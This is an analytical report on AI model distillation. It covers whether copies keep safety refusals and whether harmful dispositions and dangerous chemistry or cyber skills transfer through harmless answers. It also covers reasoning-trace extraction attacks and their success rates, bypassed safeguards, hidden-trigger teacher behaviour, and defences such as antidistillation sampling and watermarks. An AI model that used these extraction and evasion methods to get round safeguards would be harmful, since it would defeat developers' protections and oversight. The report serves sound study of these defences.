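König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the rise in the student's unsafe responses divided by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The highest ratio for Llama-2 was 0.32, and its students stayed safe until the teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals. The Llama-2 figure is less certain, because 19% of that teacher's outputs had become degenerate by then. They also did not test random alterations of the same size, so some of the effect could come from any alteration of that size.

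The first row matters for ordinary distillation. Students that learned from an unaltered copy of themselves hardly became less safe. Harmless fine-tuning did far more damage in some of Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. The difference could be because König and colleagues used much less data, or because their students trained on text very like their own. The second explanation would fit Lee and colleagues' view that unfamiliar text disrupts a student more. A Chinese company training its own model on Claude's answers would be using text unfamiliar to that model.

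The developer making the copy would also be using a teacher with a different base model, which is where subliminal learning seemed least likely to work. Tang and Yen tested this case. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights on opposite endings to the same 22 short scenarios to make a harm-accepting teacher and a harm-avoiding one. On ManagerBench, which tests whether a model will risk hurting people to pursue its goal or accept a worse result to avoid that risk, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25% of cases and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. Their refusals of openly harmful requests changed little.

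Both teachers then answered questions in science and reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly, so the data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They used the answers to train students from three other base models. An 8-billion-weight Granite model from IBM avoided harm in 52% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 59% and 31%. When Tang and Yen made the teachers from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and the Granite student showed little of it.

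To find out what caused the difference, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers would choose different next tokens after the same preceding text. These made up about 2% of all positions and often fell at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 percentage points to 10, and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect. They also had other models paraphrase all the answers before training, but a gap remained in every combination of paraphraser and student they tried. Filtering answers for correctness, as DeepSeek did with R1's, would not remove such a disposition.

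The effect of later safety training depended on the method. Tang and Yen used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, on students of the harm-accepting teacher and of the unaltered Qwen3 model. It cut the Qwen2.5 students' compliance with HarmBench requests from about 21% to 7% or less, and the Granite students' from 7–9% to 0.5%. All of the students also avoided harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than students of the unaltered one. That gap narrowed from about 15 points to 13 for Qwen2.5 and from about 17 to 7 for Granite. Another method, supervised safety training, raised the students' compliance with HarmBench requests to at least 60%.

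This kind of transfer could benefit a copier. All three students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. If Claude is more cautious than the model learning from it, that model might pick up some of the caution along with the programming answers. We can learn little from the experiment about how large the effect would be, because Tang and Yen deliberately pushed their teachers in opposite directions. The students also did not become consistently better or worse at refusing the requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

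Refusals may be harder to pass on than a general disposition because they appear only in particular circumstances, while a disposition can affect the choice of words in any answer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) is consistent with this. Researchers gave teacher models a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared, and the teachers followed it almost perfectly. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students that saw the teachers' full probabilities could inherit much more. Behaviour related to particular benchmarks did pass through text, even number sequences. A harmful request works somewhat like the trigger, so a copier who never sends one gets little evidence of how the teacher would respond.

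A teacher model can also transfer a disposition when it only grades a student's answers. Tang and Yen had two student models write their own answers while a Qwen3 teacher scored them. The Granite student later avoided harm in 33% of cases when its teacher was harm-accepting, compared with 43% when its teacher was harm-avoiding. This is somewhat relevant to Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. However, the Qwen3 teachers' scores drew on token probabilities, and a grade that Claude writes for a whole answer contains far less information.

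### Released models suspected of being students

Tests of released models show how a suspected student behaves, but not where the behaviour came from. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software flaws and carry out offensive operations. The institutes switched off the deployment safeguards of the closed American models to measure the models' full abilities, so the test can't show how much more often those models would have blocked the same tasks in normal use.

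Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that K3.1 Pro, a later Kimi model, complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They could get round these refusals, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model resists a determined attacker. It also doesn't show that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro safer than K3, because the government institutes tested K3 on long technical tasks, which may not look like requests for an attack.

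Moonshot has similarly said that its own evaluations generally showed a high refusal rate for requests about subjects such as biological weapons and assassinations. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada 'güvenlik skandalı'*, which relays a BBC report, says Moonshot was responding to the testing company Mindgard, which got two Kimi models to discuss those subjects in July. Moonshot also began an internal review. Mindgard had not established that the models' advice would work.

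These results cannot isolate the effect of distillation. Kimi's refusals could come from Moonshot's own safety training, from refusals by other models in its pre-training text, or from Claude's answers if Moonshot used them. Its failures could come from harmless fine-tuning that weakened earlier refusals, or from a decision to do little safety training on cyberattacks. Moonshot has denied that it created K3 by distillation. Moonshot would have to compare K3 with a version that had the same safety training but not the disputed answers to separate these causes. Comparing Kimi with Claude would not separate them, because their developers also made many other different choices.

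DeepSeek's published R1 students are more informative in one respect, because their teacher is known. Pathmanathan and Huang used several of them as teachers in their own experiment and counted their harmful responses. The larger models gave fewer, although DeepSeek had trained them all on the same 800,000 teacher-generated examples and all were given a safety policy in the experiment. Their base models also differed, so size may not be the only reason.

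### How far the developers' claim holds

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards. This is true of its classifiers, monitoring and account checks, which stay on its own servers, but it is too strong as a claim about refusal training. Anthropic also says, more cautiously, that copies are unlikely to retain the safeguards. That fits a copy trained only on harmless text, which has little chance to learn Claude's refusals.

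Even that version can mislead, because the copy may still refuse. A student usually starts from a model that already refuses some requests. Fine-tuning may weaken those refusals, but much of the damage in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment occurred without a teacher, so a company could cause similar damage with its own data, without using Claude's answers. The company can also train the student to refuse after the copying, as Tang and Yen did with preference training. Whether a particular copy is safe therefore depends heavily on what its owner does next, which readers cannot infer from the size of an extraction campaign.

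The experiments were also much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, which involved millions of exchanges and much larger models. Most of the experiments changed only a small set of added weights in students with 14 billion weights or fewer, and used at most tens of thousands of examples. Anthropic could test its claim about safeguards by training an open-weight model on the exchanges it logged and comparing that model's refusals with those of a copy trained on another teacher's answers.

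## Dangerous skills learned from harmless answers

Refusals and output classifiers stop a model from giving dangerous answers, but they may not keep a copier from acquiring dangerous skills. Much of what makes a model useful to an attacker is general ability, such as reasoning through a long problem, reading unfamiliar code or noticing that a step has failed. Developers sell that ability to ordinary customers, so permitted answers demonstrate it, and a student model trained only on those answers may still get better at tasks its teacher would refuse.

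Harmless and dangerous skills overlap most clearly in cybersecurity, where someone must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. OpenAI writes of its own products that a model trained on many harmless outputs from coding and defensive security work may learn skills that also apply to attacks.

The intrusions that Anthropic described in September 2026 suggest that much of an attack is ordinary technical work. The company considers AI's help across a whole operation, including reconnaissance, building tools and processing data, a more pronounced risk than its use to develop attacks on software flaws at scale. One group, which Anthropic associates with Russian espionage, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Many programmers similarly ask Claude to change a program until it passes a test. These cases are evidence of which skills help an attacker,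 but they don't show that a copied model would have those skills, because the attackers used Claude itself.

### OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries

In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of how cyber capabilities pass from a teacher model to a student model. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity.

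After supervised fine-tuning, the student that learned from the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning and, OKdiario reports, tested them with different inference budgets, which limit how much computation a model can use on a task. The student with the traces now led only at the largest budget tested, and the student that learned from ordinary outputs did better at smaller ones.

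Other accounts leave out this reversal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces "persisted at higher inference budgets". *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that students with exact traces did better after both stages, but doesn't mention budgets. Both accounts make hiding the traces seem more protective than OKdiario's version does.

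OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive capabilities. This is reasonable for attackers who can use the largest computation budget, because finding a single serious flaw in widely used software may justify a lot of computation. Against attackers with less computation, hiding the reasoning traces seems to have offered no advantage once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. Perhaps exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which only helps when it has enough computation to finish, but the reported results don't test that explanation.

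The study also doesn't show whether harmless answers teach offensive skills. OpenAI used a student trained on ordinary outputs as its baseline and measured how much the traces added. To measure what the ordinary outputs taught, it would have to compare that student with the same model before distillation, and with one trained on a weaker teacher's answers to the same tasks. The press accounts report neither comparison, and they give no scores showing how far apart the two students were.

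*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports the finding about reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues trained a model on data that a customer can easily obtain from current commercial services, then applied reinforcement learning. This improved the model's reasoning as much as using full hidden traces extracted by more sophisticated attacks. They object that researchers usually test defences immediately after distillation, as if the copier would then stop training. The experiment concerned reasoning, so it doesn't show that dangerous skills transfer equally well, but it does make OpenAI's reversal less likely to be a quirk of one company's test.

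### Testing a dangerous skill after harmless training

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with an untrained student in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They chose eight hazardous-chemistry tasks that earlier researchers had used to test a guarded version of Claude. After screening out material with an obvious dangerous use, they collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 harmless questions on a neighbouring subject.

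They used these answers to fine-tune four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion weights. All four had already been altered so that they would not refuse. If a student did better on the hazardous tasks, it had therefore become more able to help, rather than more willing because training had weakened its refusals.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between the student and its teacher the training closed:

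share recovered = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*).

Here *W* is the open-weight model's score before the training, *F* is its score afterwards, and *S* is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If the open-weight model scored 2 before training and 2.8 afterwards, and Claude scored 4, the training would have recovered 40% of the gap.

The smallest student recovered an average of 24.7% of the gap across the eight tasks, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model recovered 38.8%. The team also trained students on answers written by the open-weight models themselves, and on chemistry textbooks. Neither helped much, and some of these students got worse. The textbook students learned from continuous text instead of questions and answers, so the students trained on the open-weight models' answers are the better comparison. Their results suggest that the gains from training on Claude's answers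 came from Claude's knowledge rather than from the extra training alone.

Further tests trained the 70-billion-weight Llama model on different material. All the shares in this table use Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as the upper end of the gap.

| Training material | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer model | 71.1% |
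| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collected in a similar way to the harmful ones | 33.7% |

The last two rows show that a perfect block on harmful answers would have reduced the student's gain here by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%. The student gained more from the newer model's harmless answers than from the older model's harmful ones. The 71.1% is the share the student recovered of the gap with the older Claude model. If Claude 4 Opus is better at these tasks, as seems likely, the student recovered a smaller share of the gap with its actual teacher.

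On some tasks, the student kept improving up to 10,000 training examples, the most the team tried, while on others it stopped improving after 500. Even 10,000 examples are very few compared with the millions of exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic has reported.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also collected answers from a demonstration version of Claude guarded by strict classifiers. The system refused 99.92% of their original questions, although these were harmless, so they found other harmless questions that it would answer. Its 4,035 usable answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% from an unguarded model's answers. The classifiers therefore blocked many legitimate chemistry questions without reducing what the student could learn.

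### How much weight the chemistry result can bear

Eight tasks are a small sample, and the models only wrote instructions. The scores came mainly from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each answer with reference answers. Human specialists checked this method on 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. It matched their preferences 88% of the time, but always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 72% of the time. The team therefore controlled the length of the answers to keep student models from gaining much by writing more.

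In a more worrying check, the researchers had a model put realistic mistakes into good answers, and the grading method lowered the score for only 50.9% of the mistakes. In this field, one wrong detail can make a whole procedure useless, so a student could have earned a much higher score while still giving instructions that would not work. An older method, which counted technical keywords, gave the 70-billion-weight student a more alarming result of 61.5%, but it detected only 10.5% of the mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

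Most of the team worked at Anthropic, so the study is not an independent test of the company's warnings about distillation. However, the results also reflect poorly on Anthropic, because its model's permitted answers improved performance on tasks its classifiers are meant to prevent. The study would still be more convincing if researchers without a commercial interest repeated it with different tasks and graders.

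### How far a skill travels between subjects

The harmless training material in the main experiment was closely related to the hazardous tasks. To test how closely related it had to be, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Claude's answers in other subjects. Training on the closest harmless subject recovered 33.7% of the gap, and training on a related part of the same branch of chemistry recovered 28.6%. Training on two sets of questions from another branch recovered only 11.2% and 7.4%.

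Biology recovered 16.9%, with a standard error of 4.1 points, so distance from the target doesn't fully explain the results. The three lowest figures are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

The team argues that copying Claude's style cannot explain the main result, because the answers in distant subjects had a similar style and helped much less. This is a good argument that style doesn't explain the difference between near and distant subjects, but style could still be the source of the smaller gains. A student trained on biology answers might learn to set out technical material more thoroughly, and so score better in chemistry without knowing any more chemistry.

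A student might also get better at biology or cybersecurity by training on a large collection of exchanges that barely mention either. The chemistry experiment makes modest gains plausible but gives little support for large ones. A copying campaign could have a larger effect than the experiment did because it collects far more material, including long tasks with tools, and the copier may add reinforcement learning. To show this, a developer would need to publish how many of the exchanges touched on the subject and the student's scores before and after training. It would also need to train a second student without those exchanges, because even a small share of millions of exchanges can contain a lot of direct instruction.

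Kaunismaa and colleagues find the rapid drop in transfer between subjects somewhat promising for defenders. A developer might need to restrict only a narrow band of harmless science to prevent most of the transfer, and could perhaps reserve it for vetted customers. This would be much harder in cybersecurity, where the nearest harmless subjects are defensive security and ordinary programming. Programming is one of the main things people pay to use these models for, and most of the reported copying campaigns targeted it.

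### From a test score to real harm

Even with a perfect grader, we would not know how much a higher score helps someone cause harm. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the whole task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. In ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*¹⁰)¹⁰.

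In this invented example, the student gets 70% of steps right before training, its teacher gets 90% right, and training closes 39% of the gap.

| Model | Steps correct | Whole task correct in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 70% | 2.8% | 24.9% |
| Student after training | 77.8% | 8.1% | 57.1% |
| Teacher | 90% | 34.9% | 98.6% |
| Share of the gap recovered | 39% | 17% | 44% |

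A person with only one attempt would get much less from the student than the 39% suggests, while someone with ten would get slightly more. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that gets a step wrong will probably get it wrong again. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked.

A model's test scores are stronger evidence of the harm it could do in cybersecurity than in chemistry or biology. Someone attacking software can often find out within seconds whether a step worked, and the model can read the error and try again. Physical work in chemistry or biology takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a failed attempt may reveal little about what went wrong. But defenders of a live system can detect repeated attempts, so a success rate from a test environment overstates what the same model would achieve against an alert defender.

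Anthropic describes a criminal operation in which AI agents did nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. A student model that matched Claude at such long technical tasks would probably be useful to the same criminals. But Anthropic's cases don't show how close to Claude a student would have to come to be useful, or whether any existing student has come that close.

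CNAS goes further and warns of more capable Chinese models replicating the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and of what this would mean for intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. It also notes that China's security apparatus already uses models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. These uses are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the models learned the relevant skills from American models' answers, or that an operation succeeded because of them.

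Anthropic defines AI's uplift as the additional harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it. For distillation, the comparison should be narrower, between what an attacker can do with the copy and what the same attacker could do with the best other model available, including open-weight models developed without copying. A student model's gain over its own earlier version overstates that difference if the attacker already had access to something better than the earlier version.

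### What a safeguard cannot see in one answer

A classifier that screens answers one at a time checks whether each answer is dangerous by itself. In the chemistry experiment, nearly all of them were correctly allowed under that test. The main student recovered 38.8% of the gap from 5,000 answers, an average of less than a hundredth of a percentage point per answer. That is too little to justify blocking any one answer, and a stricter threshold would mostly affect people asking for ordinary help.

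A developer also can't tell from an answer's text whether the customer will read it or train a model on it. If the customer does train a model, the developer can't tell which model it is, what it already knows, whether it still refuses harmful requests, or whether reinforcement learning will follow. An answer that adds nothing to one model could supply a skill that another lacks.

The Frontier Model Forum describes copiers asking a model to explain how it grades a response, including how it finds errors and weighs different qualities. Claude might give the same kind of explanation to a teacher reviewing a pupil's harmless program. A student model can learn from thousands of these explanations how to check its own work, a skill as useful for an attack as for a repair.

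A safeguard that considers many requests together can use more evidence, such as thousands of similar questions or accounts that behave alike. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences working on whole batches of answers could be more effective. But a large number of related questions doesn't prove copying, because a company testing its own product or preparing teaching materials may also ask thousands of them. And when a copier buys saved conversations from a reseller, the developer's records may show only unrelated requests from many real customers.

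## Detecting, limiting and penalising extraction

Since a single answer rarely reveals copying, developers look for patterns across many requests and accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that use their full allowance at once, subscribers whose usage is out of proportion to their plan, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts that belong to reseller networks, then tries to link them to one organisation so it can act against the whole operation. It has also built classifiers to recognise extraction in the requests themselves.

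Finding one pattern can lead investigators to others. In the July campaign, OpenAI saw suspicious requests from just over 4,000 users, then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI now takes enforcement action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, Asianet Newsable reports. This figure measures enforcement, so it can't be used to determine how many of those accounts were really copying.

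### Why many flagged accounts may be innocent

When copiers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than copying ones. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 0.5% of which take part in copying, and its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,750 copying accounts and 9,950 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

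| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that take part | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Other accounts | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| All accounts | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 14,700 flags are right, or about 32%. In general, if a share π of accounts takes part, and the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are right is

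π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

For nine flags in ten to be right in this example, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.05% of honest accounts, or one in 1,900. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes were independent from week to week, an honest customer would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year. In practice, it would probably repeatedly flag the same unusual customers, such as a start-up that runs programming agents overnight.

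A developer that banned every flagged account would therefore shut out two honest customers for each copier. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason for a second check. If that check were as accurate as the first and used unrelated evidence, about 4,510 copiers and 100 honest accounts would still be flagged, so 98% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if it relied on similar evidence and cleared only 70% of the honest accounts, nearly 3,000 honest accounts would still be flagged, and only 60% of the remaining flags would be correct.

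An identity check can be the second check. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This is less drastic than an immediate ban, but in the example 9,950 honest people would still be asked for proof of identity. Some will have good reasons not to give it to an AI company, and a fraudster with someone else's documents may pass.

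Closing an account can also affect people who weren't responsible for the misuse. Anthropic says resellers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a ban may hit the victim of the theft. One account it investigated over virus research turned out to be a reseller's relay, which carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Flagging the account was right, but most of those customers may have had nothing to do with the research.

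Detection may also come too late. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the published reports that defences that rely on observing many requests mostly detect copying after it has happened, partly because copiers spread their requests over accounts in different places. A ban stops further collection, but the copier keeps the answers it already has.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of queries a copier can make from the number of good prompts it has. Rate limits and bans mainly reduce queries and do little to limit the supply of good prompts, which is plentiful for a company that can reuse its own customers' requests.

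### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can also limit what each query reveals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning traces. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI still sends the full trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with each later request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. Much of the recent work on defences concerns what someone can do with such a block.

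In GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI has also trained the models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and classifiers check for leaks, including in what a model sends to outside tools. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a similar restriction that prevents new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning.

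OpenAI tested its changes with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. The table gives the average success rates across six attacking models.

| What the attacks tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed both the defences and the test. It also compared two different models, so the figures don't show which of the changes contributed most. If every attempt had the same chance of success, collecting 800,000 traces, the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, would take about 1.5 million attempts at a 54.0% success rate, 89 million at 0.9% and 400 million at 0.2%.

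Some extraction attempts are more likely to succeed than others. Anthropic describes a company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. The average success rate can be low even when one method works nearly every time, so the success rate of the best known method would be more informative.

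Some outside evidence suggests that the companies' repairs work. Independent researchers found related weaknesses in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services in early July and reported them. Tom's Hardware writes that the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged the report. This evidence covers only attacks that were already known. OpenAI said in September that it still had to bring the same protections to the versions of its models that partners host. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is applying some of the newer improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

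Hiding the full traces protects less if a student model can learn nearly as much from the summaries. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, the students did so after reinforcement learning, with teachers that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The result may not hold for a large company's training run, because all the tasks were in mathematics, the students were small, and none of the teachers was its company's best model.

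A developer could cut more from the answers, but honest customers would lose out too. In a mathematical proof, for example, Javaheri and colleagues note that the steps that would help a copier are the same ones a researcher needs. They think blocking a whole subject can be a sensible trade-off. Anthropic credits Fable's cybersecurity safeguards with making Zhipu give up on that model, but says Zhipu's employees then chose other models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

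Hiding a model's reasoning also makes the model harder to oversee. O'Shei, a blogger who writes about AI, objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous system did. He concedes that the traces are not always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. OpenAI evidently values them too, since it monitors its models' full chains of thought when it uses Astra and similar models internally. Customers have to supervise their own agents with less information than OpenAI has. However, summaries can protect customers by keeping passwords and keys that appear in a trace from leaking.

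Researchers outside the companies have lost access to token probabilities as well as the traces. Libon and colleagues note that, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also removed the ability to write the opening of an answer for Claude to continue. Features like these help researchers test how a model behaves in unusual situations. Experiments on distillation itself, including those on whether student models keep their teachers' refusals, need thousands of similar questions, so they resemble the traffic that detectors look for. Developers can make exceptions for researchers they trust, but this lets them choose who examines their models.

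### Making answers worse for training

Another approach is to leave the reasoning visible and make it poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, did this by having the teacher slightly favour tokens that would mislead a student. They don't know which student a copier will train, so they use a stand-in, called the proxy. They measure its loss ℓ on a set of reasoning problems, where a higher loss means a worse performance. If the proxy took a small training step of size η on a token *v*, its loss would change by about

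η ∇ℓ · ∇ln *q*(*v*),

where *q*(*v*) is the probability the proxy gives to that token, and ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to the proxy's weights.

Computing this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same product also measures how quickly *v* becomes more likely under the proxy as the proxy's weights move towards a higher loss, so the developer can make two copies of the proxy, shift one slightly towards doing worse on the problems and the other towards doing better, and compare their predictions. A token that is more likely under the worse copy gets a positive score Δ(*v*), because training on it would probably harm a student.

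Leaving aside a setting for randomness, the teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

*p*(*v*) · e^(λΔ(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) is its usual probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would normally choose among tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that λΔ is −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The new probabilities are about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The teacher still usually writes A, but it makes its second and third choices more often, and in a long solution some of those will be mistakes.

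Savani and colleagues tested this with a teacher model of 7 billion weights and a student from a different model family than the proxy. On a test of school mathematics, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, while the student's fell from 65% to 56%. To make the student worse than it was without distillation, they had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to about 70%. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed to write each answer, though a smaller proxy would reduce the extra computation.

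Later tests were less encouraging. Using the same models and data, Libon and colleagues found that the altered traces often contained repetitive passages. Removing these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly. The researchers deliberately did not look for the strongest attack, and they warn that lawyers and regulators could rely on a defence that has passed only an easy test.

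Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its usual level, and then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. After this training, students of the two less damaged teachers did almost as well as a student of the undamaged teacher, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also left the teacher too inaccurate to be of use to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

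Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the altered reasoning mixes languages and contains malformed fragments, although customers are meant to read it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of a trace so that the alteration is harder for a copier to detect and filter out. Honest readers are then also less likely to notice that something is wrong.

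The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This works only if the suspect doesn't know about the change, and the agencies report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. The best-organised copiers may therefore be the least affected. Developers have already tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the service silently added invented tool definitions to some sessions.

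Covert alteration is a worse response to a doubtful flag than a ban or an identity check. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal or go to a competitor, while a customer who unknowingly gets altered answers keeps paying for and relying on them. In the earlier example, two thirds of the people who got altered answers would be honest. If the 9,950 honest customers each asked 200 questions a month, and the alteration made one more answer in a hundred wrong, they would get 19,900 extra wrong answers a month, some of which could end up in software or medical notes.

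Secretly altering answers would also harm people beyond the flagged accounts. For example, altered answers would have reached the people whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed to Claude. And once customers know that a developer sometimes does this, none of them can be sure their own answers are unaltered. A developer can avoid most of this harm by slowing a suspect's requests or openly withholding the reasoning summary until it has checked the account.

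### Fingerprints in a finished model

If copying succeeds anyway, a developer may want to prove it. One way is to put a watermark in the model's text, which is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Suppose a secret rule marks half of all tokens as favoured at each position, and the teacher chooses favoured tokens a little more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same habit. If a share *s* of the student's *T* tokens is favoured, and the tokens are independent, the result lies

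*z* = 2(*s* − 0.5)√*T*

standard errors away from chance. A student that used favoured tokens 51% of the time would reach *z* = 5 after 62,500 tokens, and chance alone would produce a result that high only about once in 3.5 million tests. At 50.1%, the developer would need 6.25 million tokens. Real tokens are not independent, so an actual test would need more, but a developer could still collect that much text from a suspect's public service.

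However, Javaheri and colleagues point out that watermarks often disappear when someone rephrases the text, and Anthropic says Zhipu ran its collected traces through Claude again to clean them up. Tang and Yen's student models still picked up some of their teachers' attitude to harm, even from paraphrased answers. But a general tendency towards caution could come from many teachers, so it would be poor evidence against a particular copier.

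A clear positive result would show that the student learned from the teacher's text, but not how the student's developer got that text. It could have come from public web pages or a data vendor. The teacher's developer could narrow down the source by giving each customer a different watermark, though the customer identified might be a reseller.

Outsiders would also need a reason to trust the test. A developer that tried enough secret rules would eventually find one that seemed to match a competitor's model by chance. It could show that it had not done this by depositing its rule with an independent body before releasing the teacher.

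### Contracts, courts and sanctions

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A company that bought transcripts from a vendor may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. If a reseller opened the account under a false name, Anthropic would first have to prove who was behind it. A US court could award damages, but they would be difficult to collect from a company with most of its assets in China.

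Copyright gives developers a weaker claim. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so many of a model's answers may have no copyright. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer.

Trade secret law is harder to predict. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover accounts opened under false identities. It is hard to call an answer a secret when the company sells it to anyone who asks. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify because the developer encrypts it and withholds it from customers. Distillation itself therefore has no settled legal status in the United States, but paying with stolen cards or using stolen API keys is illegal regardless of how the answers are used.

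A law against unauthorised distillation would first have to define it, and the accusers and their allies define it differently. Anthropic means a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's capabilities without authorisation, wherever the copier is based. CNAS limits adversarial distillation to work that benefits a foreign adversary or entities connected with one, which would exclude an American company that secretly copied OpenAI's models for its own use. The CNAS definition suits sanctions policy, but it would leave out copying that has the same effect on safety.

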